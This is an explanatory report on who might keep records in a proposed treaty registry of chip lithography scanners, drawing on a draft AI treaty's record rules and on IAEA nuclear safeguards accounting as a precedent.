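# Who should hold the records in a treaty registry of lithography machines

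## What scanner records contain and what they give away

A treaty registry of lithography machines would be an international list of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, with one entry per machine. No such registry exists, nor does a treaty that would need one. The idea is part of the debate over how states might limit artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI systems run on large numbers of advanced chips, and nobody can mass-produce those chips without lithography machines, which are few, large and expensive. States that agreed to limit chipmaking would want to know how many of these machines exist, where they are and whether they are running.

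Choosing who should keep the registry is difficult because the entries that would let a treaty body check a country's chipmaking would also let a rival estimate it, factory by factory. How much a rival could learn depends on what the machines do and what each record would contain.

### How a scanner works

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine then shines light through or off a master copy of the pattern, called a mask, and shrinks the image onto the film. Other equipment etches the pattern into the material underneath, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. This section is about scanners, the lithography machines that project the pattern onto the wafer section by section. The whole process of making a chip can take up to six months, according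 to the 2025 *Strategic report* of ASML, the Dutch company that leads the lithography machine industry.

The smallest feature that a scanner can print, its critical dimension (CD), follows a formula that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion:

$$CD = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ stands for the remaining optical and process factors. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns.

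Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) or longer. The DUV scanners with the finest resolution are immersion scanners, which hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to raise NA. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* lists an NA of 1.35 and a resolution of 38 nm for one such model, which puts k₁ at about 0.27. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Almost every material absorbs light at that wavelength, so these machines direct it with mirrors instead of lenses. At an NA of 0.33 and the same k₁, the formula gives a resolution of about 11 nm.

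A treaty registry should list DUV scanners as well as EUV scanners, because a fab can print one fine layer with several DUV exposures in a row, a technique known as multi-patterning. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describe in *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026) how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without owning an EUV machine. ("7 nm" is the trade name of a generation of chips; smaller numbers mean newer generations.) The method is slow and costly, since the most critical layers need two to four exposures where EUV needs one.

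### Who builds them

ASML is the only company in the world that makes EUV scanners. ASML (2026) reported sales of 300 new and 27 used lithography systems of all kinds in 2025. The company also has almost no competition in immersion scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres put its share at 90% of shipments, while Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* repeats a figure of 98.7%. The estimates probably differ because other companies sell so few machines. Nikon, of Japan, sold 11 immersion scanners in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, while ASML sells roughly 130 a year. Canon, the other Japanese maker, sells DUV machines for coarser layers but no immersion or EUV scanners.

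Outsiders know much less about China's own makers. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) builds dry scanners, which work without the water layer. The state newaspaper Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* repeats the company's claim that its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on production lines. No outside body has confirmed that number. In July 2026, Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* named a state-owned firm, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker of immersion scanners, citing one anonymous source. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. It reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* notes that nobody has published the machine's speed or shown one in public.

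A registrar could trace nearly all of today's advanced scanners back to one Dutch company's sales. The rest come from a firm that publishes nothing, and their number will probably grow.

### What a record would hold

No such registry exists, so the record below is a plausible design containing the facts an inspector would need to find and recognise a machine.

| Field | What the entry would hold | Why a treaty body would want it |
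|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The maker's number for the machine | It ties all later entries to one physical object |
| Model | Type and version, including upgrades | It fixes the machine's speed and resolution |
| Owner | The company that holds title | Somebody has to answer for the machine |
| Site | The fab and the building | Inspectors have to find it |
| Status | Running, idle, in storage or scrapped, perhaps with hours of use | Idle machines add no output until somebody starts them |
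| Service events | Repairs, new parts and upgrades, with dates | The machine may no longer match its delivery papers |
| Transfers | Sales, loans and moves between sites | Machines could drop off the list when they change hands |

The last two fields matter because scanners stay in use for a long time and change along the way. ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Many have changed owners, and ASML refurbishes and upgrades old machines for new buyers. Upgrades can also make the recorded model out of date. When ASML (2015) announced the NXT:1980Di, it offered to upgrade every older NXT:1970Ci to the same performance at the customer's site. A registry that recorded only the model at delivery would understate what the upgraded machines can do.

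Service entries also roughly indicate whether a machine is in use. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. A machine with no service entry for two years would be either idle or maintained by someone other than its maker. Either would interest an inspector, and the second is plausible, since Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have used third-party engineers and grey-market parts on older ASML machines.

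Dutch export rules also depend on the model number. In 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i from the United States, as Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* reports. It already required licences for the NXT:2000i and later immersion models. Anyone who could read the model, site and transfer fields together could see which machines had reached places their licences did not cover. The owner of such a machine would have a strong reason to keep it out of the registry.

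### What a rival could work out

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the registry shows ten NXT:1980Di scanners at one fab. An analyst can estimate the number of finished wafers per month, W, as

$$W = \frac{N \times r \times h \times u}{e}$$

where N is the number of scanners, r the wafers that each can expose in an hour, h the hours in the month, u the share of those hours that the machine spends printing, and e the number of exposures that each finished wafer needs. Ten scanners at 275 wafers an hour, running for 75% of a 720-hour month, make 1,485,000 exposures. At 40 exposures per finished wafer, that comes to about 37,000 wafers a month.

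The speed is the most reliable of the inputs, because ASML's announcement of the NXT:1980Di gives an exact figure of 275 wafers an hour. But a rated speed holds only under stated conditions. Nikon's *Lineup* rates a comparable immersion scanner at 280 wafers an hour or more with 96 shots per wafer, where a shot is one printing of the mask pattern on one section of the wafer. A product that needs more shots per wafer runs more slowly.

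The 75% is an assumption. ASML claims uptime above 97% for this model, but uptime includes hours when a machine is ready to work but waiting for wafers. Only the fab knows its true figure, which is somewhere below 97%.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives 40 to 50 mask layers for a 28 nm chip, 60 at 14 or 10 nm, and 80 to 85 at 7 nm. The figure of 40 exposures per wafer therefore fits a fairly old generation of chip, and only if the ten immersion scanners print every layer. In practice, fabs print coarser layers on dry scanners, which lowers the number of immersion exposures per wafer and raises the output that ten machines can support.

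Changing one input at a time moves the answer like this:

| Change to the example | Wafers a month (approx.) |
|---|---|
| None | 37,100 |
| 11 scanners instead of 10 | 40,800 |
| Newer model, 330 wafers an hour | 44,600 |
| Older model, 175 wafers an hour | 23,600 |
| Printing 50% of the time | 24,800 |
| Printing 97% of the time | 48,000 |
| 80 exposures per wafer | 18,600 |

The 330 figure comes from ASML's page for a later version of the same machine, *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*. The 175 figure comes from Raaijmakers (2021), who traced the speed of ASML's immersion scanners from the NXT:1950i onwards.

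The example's figure seems high. Semiconductor Engineering also cites a model fab from the University of California, Berkeley, that starts 50,000 wafers a month and needs 50 scanners or similar machines, or 1,000 wafers per machine, compared with 3,700 in the example. Slower equipment may account for much of the difference. The same article describes earlier scanners that processed 100 wafers an hour, and at that speed the formula gives 1,350. Queues and set-up time could explain the rest. An analyst would do better to treat the formula's result as an upper range for capacity than as a forecast of output. The result also counts wafers, not working chips. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that as few as 20% of the chips from SMIC's 5 nm process work, and no field in the registry would record that share.

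### Which fields do the revealing

The formula multiplies or divides by every input, so a 10% error in any of them shifts the answer by about 10%. A field is therefore more sensitive the less a rival already knows about it.

The number of machines matters most on that measure. A maker's annual report gives its total sales, but not how many machines are in a particular fab. The model matters nearly as much, since the immersion machines in the table differ in speed by almost a factor of two. The model also shows the type of scanner, which speed alone would not. Nikon's brochure *Semiconductor Systems* rates dry machines at 200 to 280 wafers an hour, close to the immersion figure, though their resolution is far coarser.

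The site may give away more than any field except the count, even though it is not in the formula. Someone who knows which fab holds the scanners can often tell which generation of chip it makes, and so whether to divide by 40 or by 80. Uptime also ranges over about a factor of two. Unlike the other fields, it changes from week to week, so a log of it would show when a fab was starting a new production line or had run short of parts.

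Serial numbers might reveal how many machines a secretive maker has built. If the company numbers its machines in sequence, a few serial numbers are enough for a fair estimate. Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way in the Second World War. For ASML machines, disclosing serial numbers is mostly harmless.

Rivals already make these estimates without a registry. Fedasiuk and Torres started from the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024. They assumed that Chinese buyers took 70% of them, China's share of ASML's overall DUV sales, or about 90 machines. They also assumed that each machine could make up to 2.4 million wafer passes a year, and concluded that the 90 could sustain several million 7 nm-class wafers. But to make 2.4 million passes, a machine would have to process 275 wafers an hour for every hour of the year. At 80 exposures per wafer, the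 90 machines would then yield 2.7 million wafers, and a running time of 75% would reduce that to 2 million.

The objection therefore has some force for national totals, which an outsider can estimate from public figures to within a factor of about two. It is much weaker for a single fab in a single month, where an outsider has to guess how many scanners there are, which models they are and how long they ran. A registry would supply all three.

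### Who might hold the records, and how to judge them

The custodian is the body that holds registry records and decides who may see them. There are four candidates. A national authority is a government body that collects records from the operators in its own country and reports them under the treaty. An international secretariat is a permanent staff that receives and checks states' declarations, which are their formal statements of what they hold. A manufacturer could act as custodian because it already has vendor-held data, the sales, service and machine-status records it keeps for its own business. Or rival states could hold each other's records directly, with each free to check the other's entries against its own observations.

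Five tests serve to compare them.

The records are accurate if they still match the machines on the factory floor after resales and upgrades, including machines from makers that publish nothing.

Independence means that the party under scrutiny cannot alter its own entries. A government that wants to hide ten scanners should not be the only one writing the list, and neither should a company that has sold machines it should not have.

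Confidentiality is the custodian's ability to keep the revealing fields from competitors and foreign militaries. It is hard to combine with accuracy, because the details that make a record easy to check (the site, hours of use and service dates) are the ones an owner most wants to protect.

Survival refers to the records the remaining parties still have the day after a state leaves the treaty. Because scanners work for decades, an old list remains largely useful, but only to those who hold a copy, and each unreported sale or upgrade makes it less so.

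Acceptability is whether rivals would agree to the arrangement. The United States and China would both have to agree, and so would the Netherlands and Japan, where the leading makers are. A candidate that does well on the other tests can still be ruled out by this one. ASML may well have the best scanner records in the world, but China could refuse to let a Dutch company, bound by Dutch export law, keep the official count of Chinese machines.

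## How a draft AI treaty would keep hardware records

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, have drafted a treaty that would need hardware records. Its fifteen articles, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), are meant to stop anyone from building AI systems substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The researchers offer the text as an illustration, leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write, and accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

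The draft limits how much computing anyone may use to train an AI system, and it relies on keeping track of chips to enforce the limit. So its record-keeping rules are much more detailed for chips than for the machines that make them.

### The register of chips

Article III sets up an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body (CTB). The Council, whose first members are the United States and China, decides policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of the CTB. The CTB, a secretariat in the sense used above, receives declarations and coordinates inspections.

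Under Article V, every member state has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to give the CTB a register of its AI chip clusters. A cluster counts if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where these exist. States must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the CTB must approve the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until the CTB certifies its destruction.

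Each government compiles its own register, much as states account for their own nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The CTB can then check the entries through inspections and requests for chain-of-custody records, which document who held an item and when. The draft does not specify which office in each country should compile the register. It requires a domestic agency only in Article IX, to enforce limits on AI research.

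### What the draft asks about chipmaking equipment

Under Article VI, the CTB coordinates the monitoring of fabs that make AI chips and of key inputs to production. The commentary names EUV lithography machines as one such input. DUV scanners could fall under the article too, because the draft's definition of AI chipmaking equipment includes all lithography equipment.

No state may sell or transfer this equipment unless the CTB authorises and tracks the transfer. The CTB would therefore have a log of transferred scanners, but none of the fifteen articles requires a list of the scanners already installed.

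| | AI chip clusters | AI chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|
| First inventory | Within 120 days | None required |
| Updates | At least every 90 days | None required |
| Details to record | Location, type, quantity, serial numbers, connections | Not specified |
| Transfers between members | 14 days' notice and CTB approval | Consensus of the Executive Council, with tracking by the CTB |
| Retirement | CTB certifies destruction | CTB oversees the closure or conversion of a whole fab |

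The missing inventory matters because a log of transfers gives only part of a count. The number of scanners in a country at time t is

$$S_t = S_0 + A_t - D_t$$

where S₀ is the number on the day the treaty starts, A the arrivals since then (including machines built at home) and D the departures and scrapped machines. Article VI would supply most of A and D. For scanners, though, S₀ would make up most of the total for many years, because the machines last for decades. Inspectors could count the scanners in a monitored fab if an annex told them to. A machine in a warehouse, or in a fab that nobody had declared, would appear on no list. Article VI is also supposed to prevent unmonitored supply chains, and an unexplained gap in the scanner count would be an early sign of one.

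The draft's distinction between AI and non-AI equipment creates a second gap. Member states may freely trade equipment for making other advanced chips among themselves. But a scanner prints whatever pattern is on the mask, so the same machine can make phone processors one month and AI chips the next. If equipment were classified by the buyer's stated purpose, a fab could import a scanner for phone chips without asking anyone and later switch to AI chips. Scher and colleagues leave the precise list of equipment to an annex, so negotiators could close this gap there. The simplest way would be to list every scanner able to print chips of the 28 nm generation or newer, which is where the draft's definition of advanced chips already begins.

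Where the transfer rule applies, it covers transfers within a country as well as between countries, and each one needs the agreement of both the United States and China. ASML could not deliver a scanner to an AI chip fab in Arizona without China's consent, and a Chinese company would need American consent to move one between two such fabs in Shanghai. Scher and colleagues justify the rule by the long life of the equipment. AI chips typically wear out or become outdated within a few years, but a state that joined the treaty, built up a chip industry and then left could keep making chips for many years.

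The Council would have a heavy workload. If all the immersion scanners ASML ships, roughly 130 a year, counted as AI equipment, it would have to decide two or three cases a week, not counting EUV machines, resales or other equipment. Either member could also hold up the other's deliveries for reasons unrelated to AI. An owner who expected a refusal would have a reason to move a machine without reporting it, so the rule could make the records less accurate.

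### Who could read the records

Article X requires the CTB to protect commercial and state secrets. It also requires the CTB to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including registers, so that each can check compliance for itself. The CTB may not filter or withhold anything.

If negotiators added a scanner register on these terms, the United States and China would both get all of its data. American analysts could then estimate the output of each declared Chinese fab, and Chinese analysts could do the same for American fabs. Other members do not have the same right to the data, though the Council may share sensitive information with states it invites to its discussions. Japan, for example, would have to send its records to a body that passes them to China, with no guarantee of seeing China's.

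The draft protects some secrets at an earlier stage. Inspectors who visit a suspected site pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, and Article VII allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive data centres. The draft has no equivalent provision for fabs. Since the CTB cannot withhold anything from the two powers, a fab owner who wanted to keep a figure from a rival government would also have to keep it from the CTB.

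Wide copying helps the records survive. If one power left the treaty, the other would still have everything the CTB had passed on. The draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment under supervision. Supervisors would need a list of that equipment to know when the job was finished. Enforcement would be uncertain even with a list. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

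### How the vetoes would affect a custodian

Scher and colleagues deliberately keep the central body weak, giving the CTB only the functions that have to be central. They expect the United States and China to insist on verification based on their own analysis, and they cite US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties, which left verification to the parties. This is a serious argument against a powerful central custodian, since neither country is likely to join a treaty under which an international office could overrule it on national security.

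The drawback appears when the records are in dispute. Suppose China has declared ten scanners at a fab and the United States has evidence of an eleventh. Once the United States raises the matter, China has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. China would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council approves inspections by consensus, and China is a member, so it can block the inspection. The United States could do the same if the roles were reversed, but a state outside the Council could not.

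The United States would then have to rely on the CTB's routine monitoring and its own intelligence. It could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, with the draft's "protective actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes. The dispute could become very dangerous before a neutral party had counted the scanners.

Either power could also use its veto to stop the CTB from adding a service history field to the register or changing which machines count, or to block the budget for record-keeping. Neither could take back data already shared, so the draft protects old records better than it protects anyone's ability to check them.

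Governments that verify on their own will probably find scanners harder to track than data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, unless they have been deliberately hidden. Satellites cannot count the scanners inside a fab. An outside government would learn more from the manufacturer's sales and service records, but the draft gives manufacturers no regular part in verification. It does protect whistleblowers, including suppliers, so an ASML engineer who found a scanner in the wrong place could report it, but only if that engineer was willing to speak up. If manufacturers had a duty to report, the CTB would have a second set of records to compare with each state's declarations.

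### Other proposals

The draft's approach to chips resembles one in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier survey by two researchers at the same institute (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart recommend finding AI chips once, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring fabs, and then continuing to monitor them. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect and could be small, since developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. They also argue that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. That argument is even stronger for scanners, which are far fewer than chips and come mostly from one company. The survey's tools include fab inspections and chain-of-custody records, but it focuses more on methods than on which institution should hold the results.

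*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more centralised plan, in which an international body would keep a secure registry of regulated chipmaking items. The body could be modelled on the IAEA or on the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Its reporting rules would cover toolmakers, component suppliers and fabs, so they would apply to ASML, which the MIRI draft leaves out of its system. Tags on physical parts and tamper-resistant transfer records would help auditors follow each item, and customs agencies would monitor borders.

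Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a separate registry of chip output, in which inspectors would compare entries with fab logs, shipping papers and buyers' records. Comparing independent records to find discrepancies is called reconciliation, and it would work equally well for scanners. To escape detection, a false entry would have to match papers held by several other parties.

The plan has two weaknesses as a model for a scanner registry. Its list of regulated items names EUV machines but no DUV scanners, although SMIC made 7 nm chips with DUV scanners alone. The list is open-ended, so this is easier to fix than the second weakness, which is who decides the registry's scope. For the chip registry, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a working group of American and European agencies and the "Chip 4" countries (the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) could define which chips count.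 China is not in that group and would have good reason to distrust a registry whose scope its competitors had decided.

Other authors give less attention to who keeps the records. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists control of EUV machines and inspection of fabs among its measures on chip manufacturing, but does not specify there who would keep the records. Koopmanschap, who also worked on the centralised plan, and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven included a registry of chip locations, but only two, the MIRI draft and the centralised plan, included export controls on fab equipment.

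Koopmanschap and Barten also give a reason why the tracking of chipmaking equipment could be left until later. They argue that fabs capable of making frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. If AI developers come to need less computing power, secret fabs will become more feasible, but small hidden data centres will become a problem sooner. They still think that tracking the equipment would strengthen controls on fabs as secret ones become more feasible. However, if a registry started late, more scanners would already have changed hands and their history would be harder to reconstruct. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run the controls and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

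*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises international proposals, including the researcher Belfield's plan for an agency modelled on the IAEA, for depending on technology that is not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and ways to verify compliance without exposing private data. The lack of good chip meters is no obstacle to a scanner registry, because an inspector can read the serial number on a machine. Verification that protects private data would matter if states agreed to be checked but refused to let their rivals read the entries.

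## National accounting under IAEA safeguards

The draft treaty would have each government compile its own register and an international body check it. States have accounted for uranium and plutonium this way since the early 1970s under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries do not turn peaceful nuclear material into weapons. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, including China, have looser agreements. IAEA safeguards are the closest precedent for a registry kept by national authorities. Two governments have seriously deceived the IAEA, and their cases show where the system fails.

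The rules come from the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 7 requires each state to keep a system of accounting for and control of its nuclear material, or SSAC. The IAEA verifies what that system reports and must make its own measurements and observations to do so. Paragraph 31 requires the agency to make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessarily repeating its work.

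The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares safeguards accounting to auditing a bank. The national authority is like the bank's internal auditors, and the IAEA is like an outside firm that checks that the managers themselves are not taking money. In safeguards, the government is the manager under suspicion. *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security*, by Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs, contrasts this with the accounting a country does for its own security, which guards against criminals and terrorists. A country could be very good at catching thieves and still lie to the IAEA. Likewise, a national scanner authority might quickly catch a company that moved a machine without permission, but nobody should expect it to catch violations by its own government.

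### One fuel assembly, from the ledger to Vienna

Suppose a fuel factory sends one fresh fuel assembly, a bundle of metal rods filled with uranium, to a power station in the same country. The assembly has its own number and holds 460,000 grams of uranium, of which 18,400 grams are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

The factory and the power station are separate material balance areas, which are places where the operator can determine how much material comes in, goes out and is present. Most nuclear facilities form a single area, though large ones may have several. The station can move the assembly from one storage rack to another without telling the IAEA, but it has to report anything that crosses the area's boundary.

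The fuel assembly arrives on 9 March. The station's accountant enters its number, its weight, the date and the area it came from. The accountant uses the factory's weight because the IAEA wants receipts recorded at the shipper's values. If the station later measures a different weight, it records the gap separately as a shipper/receiver difference.

The operator then prepares an inventory change report and sends it to the state authority, the office that runs the SSAC at national level. Under the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), this office should check the report for errors and omissions before passing it on in the agreed format. One version of that format, *Subsidiary Arrangement*, gives domestic receipts the code RD and imports the code RF. The factory reports the shipment through the same office.

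INFCIRC/153 sets these deadlines:

| Report | What it contains | When the state must send it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | All nuclear material under safeguards when the agreement takes effect | Within 30 days of the end of that month |
| Inventory change report | Arrivals, departures and other changes in an area | Within 30 days of the end of the month of the change |
| Material balance report | The books compared with a physical count | Within 30 days of the count |
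| Physical inventory listing | Each batch present at the count | Attached to the material balance report |

The report on the assembly is therefore due by 30 April. A transfer on 1 March would have the same deadline, so the IAEA can learn of a transfer two months after it happens. That delay is tolerable for fuel because turning fresh reactor fuel into a bomb takes much longer. Whether it is tolerable for scanners would depend on how quickly a hidden fab could put a machine to use.

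The initial report lists all the material already in the country. The MIRI draft has no equivalent list for scanners. The IAEA uses the report to set up its own inventory of the state's material, which it updates from later reports and inspections. The state can send corrections, but according to the IAEA handbook, the agency's information system keeps an audit trail of all changes, so the state cannot quietly rewrite the agency's copy. The state's own records are less durable, because the model agreement requires it to keep them for only five years. A scanner registry would need a much longer retention period to match the machines' working life.

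### Balancing the books

From time to time, the operator of each area counts or measures everything in it and compares the result with the books. The book inventory B and the material unaccounted for, MUF, are

$$B = P_0 + I - D$$

$$MUF = B - P_1$$

where P₀ is the last physical inventory, I the increases since then, D the decreases and P₁ the new physical inventory. A positive MUF means that the operator found less than the books predicted. Here are two invented examples, one for a plant that processes uranium powder and one for a store of fuel assemblies:

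| | Powder plant (kg of uranium) | Fuel store (assemblies) |
|---|---|---|
| Last physical inventory | 1,000 | 50 |
| Increases | 500 | 12 |
| Decreases | 450 | 10 |
| Book inventory | 1,050 | 52 |
| New physical inventory | 1,047 | 51 |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 | 1 |

The missing 3 kg at the powder plant may be due to measurement error or to powder stuck in pipes and filters. Operators can only measure bulk material, such as loose powder, liquid and gas, and every measurement has some error. If the errors in this balance have a combined standard deviation of 2 kg, a plant with no theft would be out by 3 kg or more, in either direction, about 13% of the time. Theft of 3 kg could also produce the same figure. The handbook therefore treats MUF as an estimate of what might have been available for diversion, not as proof that diversion took place.

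The missing assembly is different because it is an item, a separate object that the operator can identify and count. The IAEA normally expects a MUF of zero at facilities that hold only items, so either someone has miscounted or made a wrong entry, or the assembly is gone. The books also show which identification number to look for.

### Scanners as countable items

Scanners are clearly items with serial numbers, so nobody could explain a missing one as measurement error. A fab has few enough of them for an inspector to see each one in a day or two.

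Seals simplify the accounting further. If an inspector puts a tamper-indicating seal on a container and later finds the seal intact, the earlier measurement of the contents still stands. Inspectors could seal a stored scanner in its crates in the same way, but engineers have to open a working machine for maintenance.

A fuel assembly keeps the same identification number as it loses uranium and gains plutonium in the reactor. The operator calculates both amounts and reports them as inventory changes, even though nothing has crossed the boundary. A scanner registry could apply the same rule to upgrades.

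A scanner may be harder to identify than a fuel assembly. Engineers can replace many of its large parts, and somebody could move a number plate from a scrapped machine to an undeclared one. Recording the serial numbers of several major parts, such as the lens and the wafer stage, would make this swap harder.

Negotiators would also have to decide how large each balance area should be. Larsen and colleagues explain that domestic security calls for many small areas, so that staff can quickly find where a loss occurred. The IAEA does not need this and can use fewer, larger areas, sometimes a whole site. For scanners, one area per fab would be a sensible compromise. The owner could rearrange machines inside the building without reporting it, but every move to another fab would appear in the accounts. If a campus with an old fab and an advanced one counted as a single area, scanners could move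 between them unreported.

The comparison is limited because the IAEA's accounts list material, not machines. States do describe the layout of important equipment when they submit a plant's design, and those that have accepted additional obligations also report trade in certain items. So the IAEA has shown that countries can keep item accounts for decades, but it has never kept a full inventory of a country's production machinery.

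### How the IAEA checks a state's figures

Inspectors first compare the state's reports with the operator's ledger and its supporting documents. Then they count the items of nuclear material, read their identification numbers and measure some of them with IAEA equipment. At plants with bulk material, they also take samples for the agency's own laboratories and test the operator's instruments against known standards. Seals and cameras cover part of the time between visits.

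INFCIRC/153 limits IAEA inspections in the state's favour. On a routine inspection, inspectors may see only the records and the "strategic points" agreed in advance. They usually give a day's or a week's notice, depending on the material, though they may make some visits unannounced. The maximum for a reactor or a sealed store is 50 inspector-days a year. If the state objects to an inspector, the IAEA has to propose someone else.

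Inspectors often check a random sample. If d of N entries are false and inspectors check n of them, the probability of finding at least one false entry is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-d}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If five of 50 items on a list are false entries, ten random checks have a 69% chance of finding at least one. If 50 of 500 are false, ten checks still have a 65% chance. A sample does not have to grow in proportion to the list, which is one reason large areas suit the IAEA, as Larsen and colleagues note. Sampling is much worse at finding a single false entry, which ten checks among 50 items would find only 20% of the time. One extra scanner matters under a treaty on chipmaking, so inspectors should check every machine at a fab.

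The IAEA also considers the quality of the SSAC when it decides how much to inspect. It checks whether reports arrive on time and agree with its own findings, and whether the system is independent of the operators. Good accounting can therefore reduce inspections, but a capable authority can also prepare convincing false reports. A scanner treaty could reasonably reduce the time spent correcting clerical errors in a well-run country, but it should be more careful about reducing physical counts of the machines.

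### Matching shipments with receipts

Every transfer should produce two reports, one from the sender and one from the receiver, which the IAEA compares in a process called transit matching. In early 2016, Oak Ridge National Laboratory brought together officials from the IAEA, Euratom, Canada, Japan and the United States to discuss how to improve the process. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) reports that the IAEA was receiving about 900,000 transaction reports a year, some 500,000 of them for transfers. Its software could match about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones, and staff had to deal with the rest.

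Most of the causes are mundane, such as the receiver using a different batch name from the shipper, or the two using different codes for the same material. Officials at the meeting worked through invented cases, including an export addressed to a facility that had already closed and a ship that broke down and returned with its cargo after the state had reported the export. Another cause is that nuclear-weapon states report some transfers voluntarily, so one side may send a report when the other does not.

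Domestic reports pass through one authority, which can make both sides use the same names and formats but could also make two false reports agree. The difference between 95% and 25% therefore does not show that domestic reports are more truthful. Foreign reports come from separate governments, which is partly why they are harder to match and also why a match between them is better evidence.

Even when the shipper's and receiver's reports match, they may be less independent than they seem. Gilligan and colleagues advise receivers to use the shipper's batch name and quantities because this helps the software, but a clerk can copy both from the shipping papers without looking at the material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires American companies that import certain nuclear material to fill in both the supplier's and the receiver's parts of the transaction report, while American exporters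 normally fill in only the supplier's part. The independent record of an import therefore has to come from the exporting country. In a scanner registry, the receiving fab should have to report something not on the delivery papers, such as a photograph of the installed machine with a code that the secretariat issued that week.

Even with resales and internal moves, a scanner registry would have so few transfers to match that a small office could investigate every mismatch by hand.

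### Weak national authorities

Some mismatches remain open for months, years or even decades, according to Gilligan and colleagues, and they become harder to resolve with time. The proposed remedies suggest that the difficulties can be basic. Gilligan and colleagues ask each state to name a contact for questions about matching, train its staff at least once a year and set up a shared email address that will still work after the responsible official leaves the post.

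The IAEA has reported wider problems in its annual safeguards statements. Some states had no safeguards authority. Others had one that lacked the legal powers, money or technical skill for the job, and some authorities supervised operators too loosely to ensure that the data were sound.

Since 2004, the agency has also sent advisory missions to states that ask for a review of their SSAC. IAEA (2021) counts 24 missions in 23 countries. Each mission reviews the state's laws, accounting, import and export controls, inspections and staffing, then gives the state a report with recommendations. The missions probably help governments that want to improve, but they are a poor guide to how common weak authorities are, because a government with something to hide can choose not to request one.

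A weak national authority and a dishonest one can produce similar records. For example, a report may be late because the office is understaffed or because the government is stalling. A registry should therefore invest in training and good software even if its main concern is cheating, because honest mistakes make cheating harder to detect.

The IAEA handbook also recommends that the authority be independent of operators and of anyone who promotes nuclear energy. Governments might find similar independence difficult to achieve for chips. The US Department of Commerce, for example, has paid subsidies to chipmakers and enforced export controls on chip equipment. An office whose minister wants new fabs to succeed may be reluctant to report that one of them has an unregistered scanner.

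### Euratom

In the European Union, operators report to a regional body, the European Commission. It runs the safeguards of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which dates from 1957. A power station in Germany sends its accounts to the Commission, which checks them and prepares the reports for the IAEA. The Commission has its own inspectors and can penalise operators that break the rules. Euratom safeguards also cover civil material in France, which has nuclear weapons, but not material for defence.

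No single government in Euratom can change its operators' reports before they reach the IAEA, which makes the records more independent than those of an ordinary state system of accounting and control (SSAC). But members of a regional body may share an interest in protecting their industry, so the IAEA still verifies Euratom's accounts and sends its own inspectors.

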